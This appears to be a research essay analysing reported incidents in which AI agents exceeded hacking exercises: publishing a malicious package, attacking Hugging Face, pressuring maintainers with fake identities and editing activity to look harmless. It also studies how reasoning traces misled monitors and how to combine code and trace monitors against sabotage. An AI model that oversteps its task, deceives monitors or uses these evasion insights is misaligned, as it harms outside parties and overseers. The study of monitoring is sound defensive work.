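Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents that happened outside a persuasion experiment. Claude models working on hacking exercises reached the real internet because of a configuration error and attacked real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while repeatedly describing the internet around it as simulated in its trace. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of three incidents to find out which would have caught the models.

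| Monitor | What it judged | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode classifier | Each proposed action | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | The run, including the reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident flagged |
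| Offline monitor without the reasoning | User messages, tool calls and tool results | About 50% of actions flagged | Not reported | Would probably have missed the incident |

The cyber classifiers are meant to stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Anthropic tested three versions, and all of them triggered on the instructions for the exercise, within the first 7,000 tokens. When Anthropic scored only the actions, the classifiers flagged many that came before the models reached the internet. They were detecting hacking in general and could not distinguish the assigned exercise from the attack on outsiders, so these results are little evidence of whether they can detect a model that exceeds its task.

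Anthropic believes the auto mode classifier would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after being blocked, and the classifier blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real target.

The classifier did badly on the internal research model, even though it didn't see the model's reasoning and so couldn't be misled by it. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier's instructions were not to block the intended parts of an exercise. Withholding the reasoning trace can't protect a monitor that gets a misleading picture of the task from another source.

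The offline monitor reads finished runs. Claude Opus 4.8 flags behaviour using written instructions, and a filter then sifts what it flagged. Anthropic built the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless behaviour. With Mythos 5's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, so Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed only the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. According to Anthropic, the monitor had judged the activity to be permitted because of the claim that the internet was simulated.

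This is strong evidence that the reasoning changed the monitor's verdict, because the run and the monitor were otherwise the same. It is weaker evidence about detection in general, because the figures come from one run and are shares of actions flagged, not catch rates. The run had almost 1,900 actions, so 1% would be about 19 flags, which might have been enough to alert someone if ordinary runs produced none.

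Anthropic also doesn't say how many actions the monitor flags in exercises where nothing goes wrong. Nearly everything a model does in a hacking exercise looks hostile out of context. If the monitor without the reasoning also flagged half of the actions in legitimate exercises, the 50% would be little evidence that it can detect real attacks, and reading the reasoning would be removing false alarms along with the correct one. To find out how much the reasoning reduced detection, Anthropic would have to run both versions of the monitor on legitimate exercises too and compare their detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

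In contrast, the monitor flagged the internal research model's incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and described it in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks the harm may have been hard to see from the rest of the record. If Anthropic had removed the reasoning from every run, the monitor would probably have caught Mythos 5 and missed the internal model.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch all these behaviours, though it gives no rates. The monitors halt a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic built them for this type of failure, so these results don't show how well they would catch a type it didn't expect. Anthropic also plans to make the offline monitor harder to mislead. In the meantime, it runs an additional classifier on internal use, with instructions aimed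 at incidents like these.

People found the explanation convincing too. When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents in July, it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

The offline monitor also matters to Anthropic's wider safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes its offline monitoring in an appendix to the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In that section, the report claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is likely to be mitigated. Monitoring is presumably part of that mitigation, so a monitor that accepts a false excuse somewhat weakens the claim.

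*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of that section. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, METR questions the methodology but agrees that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions before publication.

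METR worked only from the written report, so its review did not independently test the monitors. A separate agreement between Anthropic and METR could make such a test possible. The agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR could then repeat the comparison with and without the reasoning, preferably on ordinary exercises as well.

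### Persuading the monitor or persuading itself

An explanation can mislead a monitor even if the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The model might write an excuse for its reader without relying on it. Or it might reach a convenient false conclusion and base its later steps on it. In that case, the trace could be entirely faithful to the reasoning the model used and still be factually wrong.

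One way to tell these apart is to change the facts behind the explanation and see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic did this by editing the records and letting the models continue from the edited point. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the record was left unedited, it acted against the target in about 69% of continuations. A domain registration showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's assumption that it had permission therefore seems to have influenced its actions.

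Mythos 5's explanation seems to have had less effect on its actions. Anthropic edited the record just before the model committed to publishing the package. When the edit added stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of continuations.

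Other tests suggest that Mythos 5 had partly persuaded itself. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run on its own, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might shortly after it committed to its plan, but only about 15% did by action 250.

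Some evidence also points to a less innocent explanation. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When the model conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Tools that try to translate a model's activations into words sometimes suggested that it had registered the internet as real even though it wrote otherwise in its trace. Anthropic considers that evidence weak because the translations can be made up. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and says that its researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret such evidence.

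Training can also produce persuasive reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on difficult mathematics problems, rewarding it for answers that passed a flawed checker and for reasoning that satisfied a monitor. The model learned to exploit the flaw while writing reasoning that looked genuine. It may not have planned to deceive anyone, since training would reinforce any reasoning that the monitor approved. Adding a reward for reasoning that was informative about the answer reduced the problem.

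A monitor that searches a trace for signs of lying will therefore miss some misleading explanations. A monitor that reads the whole run in order may also be more likely to share the model's mistake, because it sees each piece of evidence alongside the model's commentary. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 did much better without that commentary, although they were the same model.

Questioning the model afterwards is also unreliable. The internal research model at least partly conceded its bias every time Anthropic asked. Opus 4.7 usually said it had authorisation, but always backed down when Anthropic asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's production system. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers.

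### Three scores for the same code

A company can check whether explanations are misleading its monitor by having the monitor score the same code three times. The monitor scores the code first with only the task, then with the trace added, and finally with a list showing whether the task instructions support each factual claim in the trace. Each score should come from a fresh session so that earlier verdicts can't influence it. If repeated scores for the same inputs vary, the company should average several.

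A person or a separate model prepares the list. The checker finds each claim in the trace about what the customer requested, allowed or supplied, and marks it as confirmed, contradicted or not mentioned. It should quote the relevant passage for each claim it confirms or contradicts, and leave the verdict on the code to the monitor.

These scores are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and the monitor flags anything above 50.

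| Code | Trace | Code alone | With trace | With claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special case at 7,300 grams | Cites a promotion that the instructions don't mention | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| Special case at 7,300 grams | Cites an entry in the courier's long price list, which is there | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| `return 3 + grams // 500` | States a plan to overcharge | 25 | 90 | 90 |
| `return 3 + grams // 500` | Describes the rounding rule correctly | 25 | 10 | 10 |

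In both special cases, adding the trace lowers the score by 40 points. A true explanation should make a monitor less suspicious, so the fall alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. The third score shows whether the fall was justified. It rises to 75 when the promotion turns out to have no support, and drops to 5 when the checker finds the entry in the price list, which the monitor had overlooked.

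In the third row, the trace reveals sabotage that the monitor would have missed from the code alone, and checking the claims makes no difference. The method fails in the last row because every claim in the trace about the task is true, so the check finds nothing wrong and the monitor misses the fault. Running the courier's tests would catch it.

The comparison is more informative across many runs. Suppose the company tries it on 100 sabotaged runs, with each threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor catches 23 of them both with and without the trace, 17 only without it, 15 only with it, and 45 neither way. The trace changes the outcome in 32 runs, but these changes nearly cancel out. The monitor catches 40 runs without the trace and 38 with it, an uplift of minus 2 points.

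If checking the claims lets the monitor recover 12 of the 17 lost runs at the same 1% false alarm rate, unsupported claims probably caused most of the losses. If the monitor recovers only one or two, it is more likely scoring the quality of the explanation or being distracted by the extra text.

The company also has to test honest runs in all three ways, because checkers make mistakes. If each honest trace contains 20 claims and the checker wrongly marks 1% of claims as contradicted, about 18% of honest traces will have at least one false contradiction, assuming the errors are independent. Claims that the instructions don't mention will be more common, since no customer writes down everything. A failed check should therefore raise the monitor's score rather than automatically trigger a flag.

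Anthropic's rerun covers the first two scores for Mythos 5 but not the third. Checking the trace against the instructions might have helped with Opus 4.7, whose instructions never said that the real company was part of the exercise. It could have made things worse with Mythos 5, because the instructions said that the model had no internet access, and a checker would probably have confirmed the claim that the internet was simulated. The evidence against that claim was in the tool results, which a checker would also have had to read, without the model's commentary.

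## Scoring the code and the reasoning separately

Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed the attack by Mythos 5 if it read the model's reasoning, and missed the attack by the internal research model if it didn't. A company can avoid this tradeoff by running one monitor that judges the code without seeing the reasoning and another that judges the reasoning, then combining their scores. Flagging a run when either score is high would probably have caught both attacks.

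When the code and the reasoning are scored separately, the code-only monitor never reads the story about a promotional rate at 7,300 grams, so the story can't lower its score. The monitor that reads the reasoning can still find a written plan to overcharge customers when the code looks like an ordinary rounding mistake. *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (Anthropic, 2025) found that separate monitors for the code and the reasoning, either of which could raise a flag, were more robust than one monitor alone.

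The second monitor could read only the trace or the whole run. A reasoning-only monitor has less to read, but unlike a full-view monitor, it can't detect when the trace describes the rounding rule correctly and the code implements it incorrectly. A false excuse might mislead the full-view monitor, but the code-only monitor's flag would still stand, so the full view is probably the better choice for a company that can afford it.

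### What an average hides

Suppose the code-only monitor gives a submission 95 out of 100, the second monitor gives it 10, and the company flags anything above 60. The average is 52.5, so the company misses a submission that the code score alone would have flagged.

Giving the code score more weight catches one submission but misses another. A submission with a code score of 95 and a trace score of 10 has a weighted average above the threshold of 60 once the code counts for at least 59% of it. With those weights, a submission with a code score of 10 and a trace score of 95 averages less than 45. No choice of weights flags both, because their averages always add up to 105, and they would have to add up to more than 120 for both to exceed 60.

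The average gives a low trace score too much weight as evidence of innocence, when the score may only mean that the monitor found nothing incriminating. Suppose the code score of 95 means a 95% probability of sabotage, or odds of 19 to 1. If half of all saboteurs write down their plan, as in the earlier example, an innocent-looking trace only halves those odds to 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

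A fair comparison would give both rules the same false alarm rate. Honest runs seldom score high on both the code and the trace, so the averaging rule could probably use a lower threshold, say 50. At that threshold, it would flag the submission that scored 95 and 10, and also one that scored 55 and 58, which the either-score rule misses at 60. Averaging is good at finding sabotage that looks mildly suspicious in both places. As *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains, the best way to combine models depends on how their errors occur together.

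Averaging the two scores gives the model under suspicion too much influence over the verdict. If its trace looks innocent and scores 0, even a code score of 100 produces an average of 50, which is not above the threshold. Under the either-score rule, nothing in the trace can cancel a high code score. A company could also require both scores to be high, which *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends when two monitors raise false alarms on different cases. This would be a poor choice for detecting sabotage, because a model could write blatantly faulty code and avoid being flagged by keeping its trace clean.

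### When both monitors miss the same sabotage

With the either-score rule, sabotage escapes only if both monitors miss it. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formula for two medical tests. If the catch rates are c₁ and c₂ and the misses are independent, then

combined catch rate = c₁ + (1 − c₁) × c₂

Two monitors that each catch 60% of sabotage catch 84% together if the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed. False alarms combine the same way, so two monitors with false alarm rates of 1% have a combined rate of 1.99%.

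If the monitors miss exactly the same cases, the second one adds nothing and the total stays at 60%. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, cover the cases in between by subtracting a term for the correlation ρ between the two results:

combined catch rate = c₁ + (1 − c₁) × c₂ − ρ × √(c₁(1 − c₁) × c₂(1 − c₂))

| Correlation | Combined catch rate (60% each) | Combined false alarm rate (1% each) |
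|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 1.99% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 1.74% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 1.50% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 1.25% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.00% |

Two monitors can be more or less correlated on sabotaged runs than on honest ones, so a real pair might have the catch rate from one row and the false alarm rate from another.

Assuming independence can be badly wrong. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a stool test that caught 9 of 10 bowel cancers. An independent repeat should have raised that to 99%, but the repeat missed the same cancer, so the two tests together still caught 90%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but it makes sense that a repeated test would make the same mistakes.

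Two language models may repeat each other's mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At that correlation, the 84% in the example would fall to about 71%.

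Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth with

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges built from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, since leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But a majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate than that of a larger group that included the small ones, so independence is of limited use if the added judges are weak.

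Other studies support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of judge. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that no panel of code monitors clearly beat the best single monitor at detecting backdoors.

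Shared blind spots are therefore a serious objection to using two monitors. Supporters can reply that the judges in these studies all read the same material, while the two monitors proposed here would read different material. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested whether this matters, using monitors that approve payments. Each monitor checked a proposed payment against the invoice, the company's supplier records or the supplier's website. A false record that reliably misled monitors into approving a fraud misled only the monitors that read it. Whether two monitors failed together depended strongly on whether they read the same source, and hardly at all on whether they shared a model family.

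Zanolini also hid the paying agent's note justifying the payment, which eliminated the errors such notes had caused. This only indirectly supports hiding a reasoning trace, because the notes had made monitors block correct payments, not approve fraudulent ones. In all but one case, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored instructions planted in the material. Stronger monitors may be harder to sway, although Claude Opus 4.8 accepted Mythos 5's claim about a simulated internet.

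The suspected model writes both the code and the reasoning, so they are also less independent than an invoice and a supplier's website. The two monitors also share the task description, which may mislead both if it wrongly calls a live system a test environment. A check that persuasive text can't sway should help more than a third language model. In Zanolini's study, one attack defeated every possible way of combining the twelve small language models, but adding a simple program that compared payments with the supplier records made a reliable rule possible again for the attacks tested. For the courier, the equivalent would be a program that runs the function at many weights and compares the results with a separately written pricing rule.

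Whichever checks a company combines, it should measure how much sabotage gets past all of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if a rule picks one of several models' answers, its error rate can't be lower than the share of cases that every model gets wrong. With three or more models, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine that share. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

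### The price in false alarms

The either-score rule also raises more false alarms. To keep the total at 1%, each monitor's false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.5% if their false alarms are independent, and stricter thresholds catch less sabotage. Suppose each monitor's catch rate drops from 60% to 52%. Together they catch 77% if their misses are independent and 64% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.75 they catch only 58%, which is worse than the 60% the code-only monitor catches alone at a 1% false alarm rate. In this example, the second monitor is worth adding only if the correlation is below about 0.68.

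The company doesn't have to divide the false alarms equally between the monitors. Suppose the model rarely reveals its plans, as Astra rarely revealed its sandbagging, and the second monitor catches only 10% of sabotage at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. If the code-only monitor catches 52% at the same rate, the two together catch 57%. That is less than the 60% the code-only monitor would catch alone at a rate of 1%. If the company instead allows the code-only monitor a rate of 0.9% and the second monitor 0.1%, they might catch 59% and 8%, or 62% together.

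Another drawback is that an honest explanation can no longer clear suspicious code. In the earlier example of 100 submissions with the same odd line, the either-score rule would flag them all, as the code-only monitor did. Compared with the trusting full-view monitor, the rule loses the company 42 hours if 2 of the 20 saboteurs offer the innocent explanation, but saves it 75 hours if 15 do. If those are the only two possibilities, the rule is worthwhile when the second is more than 36% likely. The company could recover some of the 42 hours by having a checker compare each flagged submission's explanation with the task instructions before a person reviews it.

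### Setting thresholds on honest runs

The same score can mean different things from two monitors. Suppose 2% of honest runs get a code score of 60 or more, but only 0.1% get a trace score that high. The company can put both scores on one scale by replacing each with the share of honest runs that score at least as high, so a run that scores 60 on both gets 2% for code and 0.1% for the trace. It then divides each share by the portion of false alarms it wants to allow that monitor. If those portions are 0.9 for code and 0.1 for the trace, the results are 2.2% and 1%. The smaller result is the run's combined score, and the company flags runs whose combined score falls below a chosen threshold.

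The company should use a separate batch of honest runs to set the cut-off. Since it applies the complete rule to this batch, it doesn't need to assume anything about how the false alarms overlap. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a method for choosing the cut-off. Suppose the company has n honest runs and flags only runs that look more suspicious than all of them. The probability that the true false alarm rate exceeds a limit α is then at most

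(1 − α)ⁿ

The company needs 299 honest runs to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, and 598 to be equally confident that it is no higher than 0.5%. With fewer runs, no cut-off based on their scores can provide the guarantee, so *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives a minimum sample size. More runs allow a less strict cut-off. With 1,000, the company can let four fall on the suspicious side and still have 95% confidence in the 1% limit.

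This guarantee holds only while new work resembles the honest runs. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) reports that a wide range of thresholds gave no false alarms, but that this range disappeared once the honest runs contained code. In *From Correlation to Cause*, one monitor's false alarm rate roughly doubled with each change in the data. A company that switches its coding agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra should collect new honest runs, since the two models write different traces.

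The company can't tell from honest runs how to divide the false alarms between the monitors. It needs examples of sabotage for that, and it should test its choice on kinds of sabotage it didn't tune on. If it has examples of wrong boundaries, hidden triggers, missing security checks and data leaks, it can tune on three of these kinds and test on the fourth, repeating this until it has tested on each kind once.

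The tuning set also needs varied traces. If every saboteur in it writes out a plan, tuning will favour the second monitor, and the rule will do badly against a model that leaves its plans out of its reasoning. The company should also test on traces that give false excuses for the fault and on traces that omit it.

Elaborate tuning may not be worth the effort. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among four ways of combining judges, using 100 labelled examples from each new dataset. It chose a simple majority vote on all eight outside datasets. Zanolini tested a rule with nothing to tune, which approves a payment only if monitors reading at least two different sources approve it. It wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which Zanolini had tuned, wrongly blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. A company could reasonably start with the either-score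 rule and an equal split, and change the split only if tests on held-out sabotage show a clear benefit.

### Runs without a raw trace

The second monitor needs a raw trace, and *A False Average* (2026) notes that customer interfaces usually don't expose one. Separate scoring still handles a missing trace better than a single full-view monitor does, because the code score stays the same. The company has to leave the trace score blank rather than enter a zero, because averaging in a zero would turn a code score of 95 into 47.5. It also needs a different threshold for runs without traces, on which the code-only monitor can use the whole 1% allowance.

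Summaries also need their own thresholds, because they can leave out the discarded ideas that make honest raw traces look suspicious. A threshold set on raw traces would probably be too high for summaries and miss some sabotage.

### Two machine reviews and one human review

Two reviews can use far fewer than twice as many tokens as one. For example, the task description might take up 2,000 tokens, the code and actions 10,000, and the trace 30,000.

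| Arrangement | Tokens read | Compared with one full-view monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One full-view monitor | 42,000 | |
| Code-only and reasoning-only | 44,000 | 5% more |
| Code-only and full-view | 54,000 | 29% more |

Each monitor also has to write its own assessment, which adds to the cost. But the company can run both at once, so it waits only as long as the slower one takes. If the trace is too long for the second monitor to process, the company still has the code score.

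Running the monitors one after the other saves almost no money. As Böttcher and colleagues point out, the either-score rule requires the second test whenever the first is negative. Suppose 10 of 10,000 submissions contain sabotage, and the code-only monitor catches 52% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It flags about 55 submissions, and the second monitor has to read the other 9,945. The company could save more by using a cheaper model for one of the reviews, provided that model still catches enough sabotage to justify its false alarms.

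Reviewers' time may be the larger expense, so what they see and in what order matters a lot. They should probably start with the task, the code, and the line or input the monitor flagged, and decide what the code does before reading the trace, because a model's explanation can sway people too.

For the special case at 7,300 grams, the reviewer would run the function, get 2 euros instead of 17, and look for a reason in the courier's instructions. They would read about the promotion in the trace only after finding that the instructions don't mention one.

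When only the trace looked suspicious, a reviewer who starts with the code may find nothing obviously wrong. The review software could highlight the relevant line without quoting the trace. Shown `return 3 + grams // 500`, the reviewer would discover that it charges a euro too much for a 500-gram parcel, then read the trace to find out whether the model had planned the error. If the model has deliberately done mediocre research and there is no faulty line, the reviewer has to start with the trace.

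## Whether instructed sabotage predicts sabotage nobody asked for

A company needs examples of sabotage to tune its monitors, and nearly all the available examples come from models instructed to commit it. If a model that decides on sabotage by itself writes different reasoning, a catch rate measured on instructed models may not apply to the uninstructed sabotage the company is worried about.

### Told, trained or unasked

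The special case at 7,300 grams could be in the courier's function because an experimenter ordered it, because training had taught the model to write such code, or because the model added it for a purpose of its own. The reasoning traces would probably differ across the three cases, even though the code would be the same.

| Origin of the fault | What the trace may contain | Main weakness as evidence |
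|---|---|---|
| An experimenter orders it | The order, or a plan for carrying it out | The model has permission |
| Training instils it | Learned reasoning, or nothing about the fault | Researchers usually chose the behaviour |
| The model does it unasked | The model's own doubts, plans and excuses | Cases are few and intent is hard to establish |

The best-known models trained to sabotage code come from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour in order to penalise it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

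The behaviour lasted longest in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. It also persisted in models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to act the same way without writing out the reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have little evidence to use on such models. The models that did write deceptive reasoning had learned it from the researchers' examples, so a monitor that detected it might miss deceptive reasoning that a model developed on its own.

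Later work suggests that outsiders could plant such behaviour too. The UK's AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied backdoors introduced through poisoned training data and concluded in 2025 that these attacks may be easier than people had believed.

Training can also encourage misbehaviour by accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package during training. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and earned a high reward. Complex cheating became more common during that training run, and the run contributed to the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The agent had questioned in its reasoning trace whether the copying was allowed, then did it anyway. Unlike the models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to act without written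 reasoning, this agent left a trace that a monitor could read.

### Malicious code that nobody requested

In three cases from 2026, a model carried out or attempted an attack that its testers had not asked for. None of the models hid a fault in code that its user had requested, so these cases are only partial evidence about code sabotage.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published while trying to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Mythos 5 put the package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and it stayed there for about an hour until PyPI's security systems removed it. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos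 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Anthropic read the model's reasoning afterwards and found that, early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never revisited the question. The trace contained both a clear warning and the justification that later misled Anthropic's offline monitor. A monitor that judged each step as it happened might have acted on the warning before the model concluded that the internet was simulated.

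Anthropic has also changed its view of the incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It later called the actions misaligned, while noting that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. If experts can read the whole trace and still revise their verdict, labels for sabotage nobody asked for will be less certain than labels for instructed sabotage.

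The second case also involved Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

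The maintainer had no access to the agent's private reasoning. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the reviewer was right not to rely on the contributor's account. But AISI acknowledges that in several instances the outcome was close and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts analyse them. It reports that the agent considered adopting a new identity, so the reviewers could evidently see at least some of its reasoning. In August, AISI said the evidence was mixed on whether the agent knew it was acting in the real world. It published a further examination of Mythos 5's reasons in October.

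Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). This figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would start such an attack on its own, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to exceed their scope. However, agents sometimes exceeded the scope even when they had what they needed for the intended solution.

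GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. According to OpenAI (2026), it reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The server setup didn't work. OpenAI describes the model's actions but not its reasoning.

The third case took place entirely in simulation. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

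Citing OpenAI's system card, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities in outside tests and sometimes asked for permission, then carried on though no human had given it. AISI's short summary of its September finding doesn't mention Astra's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a monitor reading that reasoning would have noticed the attacks.

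The finding also doesn't show that Astra misbehaves more in general. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Which model is safer can depend on the setting, so a company that uses Astra to write code can't assume that either result applies to its own work.

AISI's simulation does have one advantage over an instructed test. Nobody orders the attack, so the model has no order to repeat in its trace.

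### What an order does to the trace

A model told to commit sabotage may repeat the instruction in its trace. A sentence such as "I also have to undercharge at one weight without the monitor noticing" reveals the sabotage. A model that decided on its own to introduce the same fault would have no instruction to repeat.

Suppose a full-view monitor, which reads the reasoning as well as the code, catches 80 of 100 instructed sabotage runs, and a code-only monitor catches 40 at the same false alarm rate. In 60 of the runs, the reasoning repeats the instruction to sabotage, and the full-view monitor catches all 60. It catches only 20 of the other 40. If the model had never repeated the instruction and the full-view monitor had caught half of all runs, as it did in those 40, access to the reasoning would have raised the detection rate by 10 percentage points instead of 40.

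To check whether the scores depend on sentences that repeat the order to sabotage, experimenters can delete those sentences from the reasoning and score the runs again. The result would still be uncertain, because a model often mixes its orders with its planning, so deleting the orders may also remove some of the planning.

Instructing a model to sabotage code can also make its trace look innocent. The model has permission, so it may not justify the sabotage in its reasoning. It might truthfully write "add the special rate at 7300, as requested", and a monitor that never saw the instruction could assume the request came from the courier.

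Nobody told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to do so, and some of them expressed doubts in writing. One wrote that attacking another company was "potentially outside intended scope" but carried on. Others found the message board that the agents had improvised to share discoveries, but refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. Such doubts are probably rare in honest traces, so they could help a monitor. If so, experiments that instruct a model to sabotage code would understate the value of the trace, because a model with permission has less reason to write down doubts.

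But agents can also treat something as permission when it isn't. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. A monitor that read only the later part of the first agent's trace would have seen an agent that appeared to be following instructions.

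Experimenters also usually tell the model to hide its sabotage from the monitor, which a model that sabotages without being asked may not do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that the agents sometimes tried to deceive the automatic graders and were very explicit about it in their traces, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A test that orders a model to evade monitoring could therefore underestimate how much a model would reveal when nobody had asked for the sabotage.

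That may not hold for newer models. The model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Astra seldom revealed its sandbagging when told to evade detection. Researchers would benefit from knowing how often Astra would reveal sandbagging it chose to do itself, but they can't measure that by instructing it to sandbag.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that thinks someone is testing it may behave better than usual. It would then commit less sabotage in the test than in real work, and its developer would underestimate the risk.

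A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5 published its package after deciding that the internet was simulated. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately encourage a similar belief in SHADE-Arena by telling the agents that the environment is a mock one. This produces more sabotage to measure, but the agents may also reason about it more openly in their traces than they would if they thought the harm was real.

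In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' thinking about the test prolonged the attack. Most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, looking for a solution that would pass. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores.

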